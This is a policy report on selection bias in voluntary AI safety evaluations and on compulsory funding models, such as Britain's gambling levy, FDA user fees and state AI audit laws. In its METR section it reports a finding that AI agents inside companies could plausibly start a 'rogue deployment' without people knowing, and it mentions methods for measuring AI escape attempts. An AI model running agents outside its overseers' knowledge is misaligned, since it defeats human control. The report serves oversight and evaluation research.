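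This correction assumes that, among developers of the same size, joining is unrelated to safety. If the three small outsiders stayed away because they would have failed, and the large outsider would pass, the true rate is 60%, and reweighting has moved the estimate only about a third of the way toward it. In terms of the covariance formula, reweighting corrects the bias only to the extent that size explains why joining and safety are related.

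With so few members, one result can also change the reweighted rate greatly. If the small member that failed had passed, the rate would have been 100%.

Adding characteristics makes the companies within each group more alike but leaves fewer of them. Three yes-or-no characteristics (large or small, American or foreign, open or closed models) produce eight groups, so a dozen developers would average one and a half per group. Some groups would have no members, leaving no results to reweight. For example, none of the seven arrangements discussed earlier includes a Chinese developer, so giving the American members more weight would provide no information about Chinese ones.

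### Heckman's selection model

Companies may join for reasons that analysts can't observe, such as a cautious chief executive. The economist James Heckman developed a method for this problem in the 1970s. It has two steps:

1. Analysts use data on members and outsiders to estimate each company's chance of joining.
2. They then study the members' safety scores and check whether companies that seemed unlikely to join scored better or worse than their other characteristics would suggest.

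The second step works because a company that joins despite a low predicted chance of doing so probably had strong reasons that the data don't include. If such companies also score unusually well, the unobserved reasons for joining are probably associated with greater safety. Members' scores would then be too high to represent the industry.

In the standard version, a member's expected score is:

E[Y | joined] = m + c × φ(z) / Φ(z)

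Here m is the score that a company's known characteristics predict, whether or not it joins. Φ(z) is its estimated chance of joining, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. c measures how strongly the unobserved reasons for joining are associated with safety. If c is 10 points, a member that had a 90% chance of joining should score about 2 points above m, and one that had a 10% chance about 17.5 points above. Averaging m over all the companies, including those that did not join, gives the corrected figure for the industry.

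The method assumes that the unobserved influences on joining and safety together follow a bell-shaped distribution. To be reliable, it also needs a factor that changes a company's chance of joining but has no other connection with its safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a chemical company's other plants for a similar purpose. There is no obvious equivalent for AI developers, because a company's size, country and business model could all affect both its safety and its decision to join. An organiser could create one by waiving the membership fee for randomly chosen developers, if the fee was large enough to influence their decisions.

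Even then, a dozen companies would rarely be enough; Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had data on 2,735 plants. If every large American developer joins a pool and nobody else does, size and nationality predict membership perfectly, and the first step can't realistically estimate any company's chance of joining. If they predict it imperfectly, one unusual company, such as Nvidia, could still determine the result. With so few companies, a precise correction would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions, so it is more honest to publish the worst-case range.

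### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The evaluator METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies shared non-public information such as how they used these models. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without people knowing.

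METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies as well as a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The public report's six main findings covered what harm agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

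The report is good evidence that the danger existed somewhere in the industry. Selection bias can't invalidate this finding, because a danger at one volunteer is real whatever the other companies are doing. But the report can't show how common the danger was, because its four participants are only half of the eight large American developers discussed earlier. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI are missing.

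METR's main conclusion also refers to AI companies in general, without naming any. If it applies to all four participants, between 50% and 100% of the eight companies have the problem. If it applies to only one, the share is between 12.5% and 62.5%. A reader who doesn't know how many participants it applies to can only place the share between 12.5% and 100%. Including Chinese and European developers would widen the range further.

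Pooling the findings may have made it easier for companies to take part, since none would have to face bad publicity alone. But pooling also makes the public report less useful for comparing companies, and it lets a company with poor safeguards share the credit for taking part. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said METR wanted its work to inform how governments track risk. A government that used the May report to track risk would need separate evidence about the companies missing from it.

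### METR's study of Anthropic's progress

For its November study, METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff held about 15 interviews there and examined internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI in research. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to develop them.

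METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several of the estimates below.

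| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Same index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who could test only public models would have missed some of the acceleration.

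#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a much broader right than it has under its October agreement with METR on embedded evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether findings depended on that material.

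According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic's cuts included analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages of data or computing power that could slow further progress. METR said it had seen no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this because its view had changed several times. Readers can't judge how good the evidence was. Scripps News adds that the redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration in AI R&D, and that METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings.

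People outside Anthropic will therefore find it hard to narrow the published range. At 1.3 times the old rate, Anthropic would make about 16 months' worth of progress in a year, and at 3 times it would make three years' worth. Worst-case bounds don't help, because outsiders don't know what the missing evidence could show.

The redactions give readers little reason to move METR's estimate up or down. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up, and that information probably concerns the methods that work best, so the full evidence might seem to point to faster progress. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

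Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against letting a second group check the full report in confidence.

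*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a committee of the British Parliament has asked Anthropic to provide, by 4 December, either the full report or a reason for each redaction. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, made the request in a letter on 27 November.

#### What the public version of a risk report left out

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how an omission can mislead without a false statement. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading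 indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

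Neither document can show how fast other developers are improving their models. Anthropic invited METR in, but a company whose research was speeding up by more or less than Anthropic's might have had reasons not to do the same.

### What a report should tell its readers

A short opening statement can show readers a lot about what is missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but made no redactions, and that its comments led only to minor changes. METR's November study goes further in one respect, by including a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

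Statements like these still can't reveal a review that a company vetoed, which is another reason for a pool to list every review when it begins. The pool should also report who is missing, much as medical journals expect trials to account for everyone who was eligible but didn't take part. An invented pool might publish the following:

| What readers need to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Developers asked | 10 |
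| Took part | 6 |
| Refused | 3, two of them citing trade secrets |
| Didn't reply | 1 |
| Models tested | Each member's newest public model and two unreleased ones |
| Who chose the models | Evaluators chose the public ones, and developers chose the unreleased ones |
| Versions tried | 14, with every score published |
| Evidence removed | Two passages, one of them important to the main conclusion |
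| Result | 5 of 6 members passed, so the industry's pass rate is 50% to 90% |

A complete list would also include eligible developers that the organiser chose not to invite. Otherwise, an organiser could raise its apparent response rate by inviting only companies it expected to accept.

How much a redaction matters depends more on the importance of the evidence removed than on its length. A company might remove 40 pages of routine data without affecting the conclusions, or remove one number on which they all depend. Evaluators should therefore say which conclusions rely on hidden evidence and whether they would have reached the same ones without it. The case for publishing the evidence itself is especially strong in AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human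 control. Readers therefore can't rely on an evaluator having followed a standard procedure.

Evaluators may be reluctant to name companies that refuse, because they will probably want to ask them again. Companies may also insist that invitations stay confidential. A pool's organizers could set a rule about naming refusals before they invite anyone, so that no evaluator has to decide whether to embarrass a particular company. If they can't publish names, they can at least publish how many eligible developers are missing. Readers can use that number and the published results to calculate the worst-case range for a pass rate.

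## What happened in other industries when contributions became compulsory?

British gambling companies have had to pay a levy since April 2025, and it raised more than twice what they gave voluntarily in 2022–23. They can no longer cut off the money after an embarrassing study, but public officials choose the subjects and the recipients, and some charities say those officials favour groups that the industry used to fund. American drug companies also have to pay for reviews of their products, but they help negotiate the regulator's targets. Car makers, by contrast, fund the Health Effects Institute voluntarily, and it has confirmed findings that could have cost them a great deal.

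### Britain's voluntary system

Britain's old system for funding gambling research, education and treatment was only partly voluntary. Every gambling company had to contribute something each year to keep its licence, but the regulator, the Gambling Commission, had no legal power to set the amount. According to the UK government's *Major reform of gambling laws to protect vulnerable users in smartphone era*, some companies paid as little as £1. Many companies were in effect free-riding, even though all of them formally took part.

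The UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* reports that contributions rose from about £10 million in 2019 to about £50 million in 2023. Most of the increase came from five large companies, which became four through mergers. After meetings with the culture secretary in 2019, they promised to raise their payments over four years from 0.1% to 1% of gross gambling yield, the money customers stake minus the winnings paid out.

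Most of this money went to a charity, GambleAware, which paid for treatment services, public campaigns and research. In the year to March 2023, the four largest companies gave £42.9 million of the £46.5 million GambleAware received, or 92%. The companies didn't commission the research, but if they gave equal amounts, any one of them could have cut the charity's donations by about 23% by going back to a nominal payment. The charity could hardly have ignored that possibility, though the government's documents don't describe any company threatening it.

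Outsiders couldn't tell which companies were free-riding, because the Gambling Commission published yearly totals but not what each company gave. From 2020, companies had to choose recipients from the Commission's list, since some earlier money had gone to organisations with no clear connection to gambling harm.

The source of the money also affected who would accept it. NHS England stopped taking GambleAware's £1.2 million a year for specialist clinics in April 2022 because it was concerned about voluntary industry funding. Many researchers refused the money too. Suppose 10 of 20 research teams are highly critical of the gambling industry, and eight of those 10 refuse to apply. Critical teams then make up half of the field but only a sixth of the possible recipients (2 of 12), even if GambleAware treats every applicant fairly.

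Refusals probably weren't the only reason for the narrow field. The government found that a small number of researchers produced most British studies of gambling, and attributed this partly to the subject's low status among academics.

Critics also thought that voluntary money had skewed the agenda. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion article, argues that bookmakers promoted "responsible gambling" through organisations willing to take their money, and so drew attention to individual players and away from addictive products. The article doesn't compare funded and unfunded research, so it can't show how much the money skewed the agenda. The complaint closely resembles the worry that industry ties steer social media research towards users' choices and away from platform design.

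The government wanted the levy to put the independence of the funding beyond doubt, not just to raise more money. It went ahead even though the Betting and Gaming Council, whose members represent 90% of the industry, had offered to have its online members pay 1% of yield and its casinos 0.4%. GambleAware, which stood to lose its role, had long called for a levy too.

### The levy of April 2025

Ministers had been able to impose a levy since the Gambling Act of 2005 but had never done so. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) set the rates, and the levy came into force on 6 April 2025.

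| Type of licence | Rate | Levy on £10 million of yield |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% | £110,000 |
| Casinos, betting shops | 0.5% | £50,000 |
| Bingo halls, adult arcades, racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% | £20,000 |
| Family arcades, pools betting, gambling machines | 0.1% | £10,000 |

Charity lotteries also pay 0.1%, but only on what they keep after prizes and good causes. The levy rates reflect the higher levels of problem gambling linked to some online products and the higher costs of running premises. A company can't lower its rate by being safer than its rivals, so the levy doesn't directly reward it for reducing harm. The government said the evidence was too weak to charge companies for the harm they cause.

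The levy moved much of the burden onto companies that had given little, and a generous donor could end up paying less than before. Suppose a bookmaker has a yield of £600 million online and £400 million in its shops. Under the 2019 promise it would have given £10 million a year. Under the levy it owes £8.6 million, made up of £6.6 million for its online business and £2 million for its shops, before any charge for other licences. An online rival with the same total yield, which might have paid £1 before, now owes £11 million.

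Very few companies are exempt. The government first proposed to exempt any company with a yield below £500,000, but found that this would exclude about 80% of licence holders. It now exempts only those that owe £10 or less. A minister told the House of Lords that companies that don't pay may lose their licence (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. The government had expected it to raise between £90 million and £100 million a year. Companies had contributed about £53 million in 2022–23. Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments commission treatment. The two governments also share responsibility for prevention with the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the British health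 department.

#### What the companies objected to

Only 24% of industry respondents to the government's consultation agreed with its original plan for charging the levy, compared with 60% of public health bodies and treatment providers. These respondents were themselves self-selected. Only 163 people and organisations replied, and the government warned that those with strong views were probably the most likely to reply.

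Many companies hold several licences and feared paying twice on the same business. A casino, for example, may need a separate licence to maintain its own machines. The government responded by cutting the rate on machine licences to 0.1%. It also dropped a plan to treat the four largest companies as a separate category. Those companies had called the plan unfair because it would have penalised them for volunteering more than others. Charity lotteries asked for an exemption, but the law requires every licence holder to pay.

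The industry also objected to the total cost of new rules. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, an industry witness cited an estimate that the government's wider gambling reforms would reduce companies' yield by nearly £900 million, and complained that companies would also have to pay more for research and treatment. Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reports that Grainne Hurst, the Betting and Gaming Council's chief executive, was concerned about the tone of the announcement.

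Some people in the gambling industry reject the idea that its money taints research. Bruford (2026), in *Funding*, questions the usual concerns about influence, trust and data. On the other side, public health groups objected to betting shops and casinos paying less than online companies, because people who gamble in person also come to serious harm.

### Who sets the research questions now?

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees Britain's research councils, now runs most of the research programme. The research budget for 2025–26 is £22.1 million, according to Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, more than twice the roughly £9 million GambleAware spent on research in 2022–23. The research councils awarded only about £3 million for gambling studies between 2019 and 2024.

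By May 2026, levy money had paid for 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 partnerships, four policy fellows and a new research centre led by four universities. A smaller part goes to the Gambling Commission, whose budget for levy-funded research is £2.8 million in 2026–27.

No company can now stop a study by withholding its contribution. But the UK government said it would work with UKRI to set the agenda, and that the programme should contribute to its "vision for the gambling sector". The culture secretary and the Treasury have the final say on how much goes to each purpose. Both have an interest in the gambling industry, because the culture department is responsible for it and the Treasury collects its taxes. A government that wanted to avoid restricting a popular product might prefer studies of awareness campaigns to studies of how slot games keep people playing.

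There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. The research gaps the government wants filled include the effects of advertising and the harm gamblers do to people close to them, neither of which suits the industry. They also include the possible benefits of gambling, which public health campaigners are unlikely to have chosen.

Gambling companies also wanted seats on the group that would advise on spending. They argued that without them the group would be biased against gambling, while many charities and health bodies said any industry seat would damage trust in it. The government's list of possible members included clinicians, academics, charities and people who had experienced gambling harm, but no gambling companies. By December 2025, the government had renamed the body the Delivery Group, which a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) describes as a working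 group of officials and the bodies that spend the levy. In the statement, the government promises to involve people harmed by gambling in some other way, but the outside experts seem to have lost the formal role it first planned for them.

Gambling companies still control the records of how customers bet, which researchers need. UKRI plans to explore ways to encourage companies to share data. If sharing remains voluntary, a study with public money and independent authors could still have a biased sample of companies. A levy alone doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't oblige companies to share their data.

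### Who gets the money?

Companies had to make their first payments by October 2025, but money for prevention took much longer to reach charities in England. OHID announced its latest list of awards on 6 November 2026. Evans (2026), in *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*, reports that the provisional grants cover two financial years and range from £25,900 to just over £4 million.

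The largest grant went to GamCare, which runs the national gambling helpline, and about £3 million went to YGAM, an education charity. Together they will receive about 18% of the new prevention money in England. Both had also received substantial voluntary funding, including £10 million from the Betting and Gaming Council in 2020 for a joint education programme.

This doesn't prove favouritism, because both charities have trained staff and years of experience. But they gained some of that experience with industry money, so the levy can preserve the effects of donors' earlier choices even if the officials who award the grants ignore what the industry wants.

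LabourList goes further, accusing officials of refusing prevention money to some independent charities over unspecified doubts about their eligibility or finances, while approving older charities with healthy reserves after years of industry funding. It says a few more exchanges could have cleared up the doubts. *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026) gives an idea of the size of such reserves. Checking applicants' finances is a normal way to protect public money, and the LabourList article gives only the critics' side. Still, a test of financial strength works like a barrier to first-time applicants, because it is easiest to pass for groups that the old system paid and hardest for those that refused industry money on principle.

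On 6 November, OHID added seven more groups to the fund, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026). One of them, Gambling with Lives, was founded by bereaved families and is among the industry's best-known critics, so OHID hasn't excluded critics altogether. The additions don't show whether the earlier refusals were fair.

The most prominent organisation to lose out was GambleAware, which stopped commissioning services in spring 2026 and then closed. World Casino News' *GambleAware Closure* (2026) says this brought uncertainty, but that the new system could strengthen research and treatment.

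Scotland and Wales spend their own shares. The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* announced £7.9 million for health boards, local authorities and charities, including £967,000 for Public Health Scotland to build better data systems. *Public Health Wales pledges £1.4m in funding to 'de-normalise' gambling harms* (Evans, 2026) describes a much smaller programme for charities, particularly those that work with people at higher risk.

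It is not yet known whether the levy has reduced harm or changed research findings. The government has promised a formal review by 2030. Comparing levy-funded studies with GambleAware's would be a useful start, but a difference in findings could not be attributed to compulsion alone, because the levy also brought more money, a new commissioner and probably new researchers.

### American drug-review fees

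Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have had to pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. Congress authorized the fees because the agency had too few staff and reviews were slow. A company now pays more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data, plus yearly fees for its approved products. The fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing new drugs. Free-riding is nearly impossible because a company can't legally sell a new drug without approval.

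The companies can't refuse to pay, but they have a lot of influence over what they get for the money. The law has to be renewed every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry's trade associations. It consults patient and consumer groups separately. One goal is to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. The FDA can meet these deadlines by rejecting a drug, so the companies are paying for faster decisions, not for approval.

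The original terms also affected the FDA's agenda. For the first ten years, it could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and removed it in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The compulsory fees had therefore paid for what the companies wanted most, faster entry to the market, while the FDA needed other money to look for dangers that emerged later.

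*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found that typical approval times fell from about two years to a little over one during the first decade, with no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Because withdrawals are rare, the study could have missed a moderate increase.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected their figures. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found the same link. Haste may explain it, but drugs that are difficult to assess may also take longest to review and be riskier to begin with.

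The deadlines could have been worthwhile even if they did some harm. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety took away at most 56,000. The comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings, so the balance is less certain than these figures suggest.

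Drug-review fees differ from research grants because the FDA needs the money for its daily work. If Congress let the fee programme lapse, the agency would lose much of its reviewing staff. No single company can threaten that, but the industry as a whole negotiates with a regulator that badly needs a deal.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that studies air pollution, shows that voluntary funding doesn't always produce results that please the funders. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle and engine makers set it up in 1980, and each side has paid about half of its core budget for most of its history. Car makers had their own reason to contribute. Federal law barred them from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed credible research on those risks.

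The Institute keeps its sponsors away from most decisions about particular studies. Both sides can suggest priorities for its five-year plans, but an independent board governs it. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, was the board's first chairman. One committee of scientists chooses the projects through open competitions. A separate committee, which has no part in that choice, reviews the finished work and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The Institute publishes the commentary with the study, whether or not the results suit the sponsors.

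The Institute's best-known test came from the Harvard Six Cities study, in which Dockery and colleagues followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. Their paper, *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (1993), reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead.

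The Institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the original calculations, and then tested other statistical models and possible explanations, such as differences in income or climate between cities. In 2000 it largely confirmed the findings of the Harvard study and of a larger study by the American Cancer Society, though it found that sulphur dioxide might also explain some of the deaths in the larger study. These results strengthened the case for stricter limits on exhaust, especially from diesel engines, which would be expensive for car makers.

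The reanalysis is good evidence that the Institute could publish a result its industry sponsors disliked. It doesn't show that the Institute could defy all its sponsors at once, because the result suited the EPA, which had already based its limits on the Harvard study. Having sponsors with opposed interests may have been the Institute's best protection, because slanting its conclusions to please the car makers could have lost it the other half of its budget.

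One famous success also doesn't show how the Institute treats less visible questions. People remember the reanalysis because much depended on it, and those involved knew that opponents would examine it closely.

### How the systems compare

| System | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who receives the money | Selection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling before 2025 | Every licensed company, but some only £1 | Mainly GambleAware | Treatment providers, charities and researchers willing to take it | Companies choose how much to give and to whom, and critics refuse the money |
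| British levy since 2025 | Every licensed company that owes more than £10 | UKRI and the Gambling Commission, under government direction | Health services, charities, universities | Officials choose the subjects and recipients, and companies choose what data to share |
| US drug-review fees | Every company that seeks approval for a new drug, with some exemptions | FDA, with goals negotiated with industry | FDA | Payers influence which of the regulator's tasks get money and how fast it works |
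| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle and engine makers | Independent committees, after consulting sponsors | Researchers who win open competitions | Companies choose whether to contribute, and sponsors suggest priorities |

Both compulsory systems took away companies' choice of whether to contribute, but left the choice of questions and recipients open to influence. Drug companies influence these choices through formal negotiations. British gambling companies have no such role, but their earlier donations helped determine which charities were strong enough to win grants. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, but for a long time they were dishonest because each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

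The Health Effects Institute has the opposite combination, with voluntary payment and strict rules about who decides. Those rules probably matter more than review by outside scientists. The tobacco companies' research council also had scientific reviewers, but lawyers could fund projects without their approval, and no public agency paid half its costs, as one does for the institute.

Both arrangements have weaknesses. The Institute's rules couldn't make a car maker contribute, and if the EPA stopped paying, the Institute would have to shrink by about half or become an industry-funded body. The British levy is harder to withdraw, since Parliament would have to change the law to end it. But one government now makes the final decision on a budget that used to depend on four companies, and researchers who displease it have few other large funders to turn to.

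## What would a compulsory levy on AI companies change?

A levy on AI companies would end free-riding and stop a developer from withdrawing its money after an embarrassing study. It would not give researchers access to unreleased models or stop developers from choosing their own auditors. New York and Illinois will charge the largest developers a compulsory fee from January 2027, but only to cover the states' own costs. From 2028 Illinois will also require yearly audits, which each developer will buy for itself. Neither state is creating a common fund for safety research or evaluation.

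### What state laws require

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

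Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's financial regulator will charge the AI companies covered by the law "pro rata shares" of the cost of running it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither the earlier drafts nor California's similar law included this charge. The earlier drafts did require companies to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says they did so after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

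Illinois kept independent audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the laws of New York and California, neither of which requires such audits. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two thresholds as New York's law. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the results. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count.

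The Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid it to copy them or take notes. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

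California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The law explicitly makes hiring one voluntary for developers, and those that do may pay market rates.

An earlier version of the bill offered developers a strong reason to volunteer. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators dropped this presumption. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The presumption would have attracted more developers, but it would likely have caused adverse selection because it would have helped most those that expected to be sued.

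A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that only registered auditors may then sell certain audits, and that the auditors pay the yearly fees. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an agency estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily afford that, but the fee could keep out a research group of five people. Charging developers instead would put the cost on the companies most able to pay it.

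| Law | Must developers be audited? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who pays the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | No | – | Large developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Large developers |
| California, SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | – |
| California, AB 1405 | No | – | Auditors |

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than Illinois. According to a summary by BillTrack50, it would require large developers to have a yearly independent audit, and "very large" ones to also undergo continuing assessments by federally licensed verification organisations. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who is a sponsor of the bill.

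Auditors in Illinois check whether a developer complies with state law and with its own published plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it carefully. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have a harder job. As Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation describes the bill, they would judge whether the plan itself is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. That is much closer to what the public wants to know, but it leaves more room for judgement, which gives developers more reason to look for a sympathetic verifier.

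In September 2026 the bill was waiting in a House committee, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passes it, the two states' fees might disappear soon after they begin.

### Being audited and paying into a fund

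A compulsory audit and a compulsory payment correct different biases. An audit duty brings in developers that would never have volunteered, and no developer it covers can opt out because it expects bad results. But developers still choose their auditors. Illinois's rule therefore resembles Gujarat's old system. Illinois bans payment by results, but an auditor can still hope for another contract next year.

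A compulsory levy could protect evaluators' income, but it wouldn't by itself give them access to models. If the money goes into a common fund, as Anthropic says it would prefer, and the fund assigns the evaluators, an evaluator no longer loses its fee for reporting bad results. But if a law raised $100 million a year for evaluation without giving evaluators a right of access, they would have plenty of money to test public models and would still need developers' permission to test the others.

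Illinois already collects a fee from each large developer and requires an audit. With a small change to its law, the state could add the cost of the audits to the fee and choose among qualified auditors by lot. Developers would pay about the same as before but would no longer choose their auditors.

Both states must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required statement. Voluntary pools rarely publish who was eligible to join. If every eligible developer files, researchers could use the states' lists to work out which companies are missing from a pool.

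### How the EU charges large platforms

The European Union has already tried to make technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under its Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Commission charges a yearly fee to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides that cost among the companies, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year, and the other companies cover any shortfall this cap creates.

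Suppose supervision costs €10 million and three platforms have 100 million, 100 million and 300 million users. Their shares are €2 million, €2 million and €6 million. If one of the smaller platforms made a loss, its cap is zero and it pays nothing. The other two then owe €2.5 million and €7.5 million, assuming their own caps are high enough.

Meta and TikTok both challenged their first fees. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had many users and needed a lot of supervision. TikTok objected to the outside estimates of user numbers the Commission had relied on.

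On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set both companies' fees, but on narrower grounds. The court held that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and member governments can block. The Commission had instead put the method in its decisions to each company. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected this, and the Commission called the correction purely formal.

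The rulings suggest that companies will contest how a levy is calculated even when the sums are tiny for them, although no ruling found that a fee on technology companies was unlawful. New York and Illinois may face the same kind of dispute over calculation, under different law, because neither statute specifies what "pro rata" shares should be proportional to. If five developers split a $10 million bill equally, each would pay $2 million, whereas a developer with 4% of the group's revenue would pay $400,000 if the shares were based on revenue.

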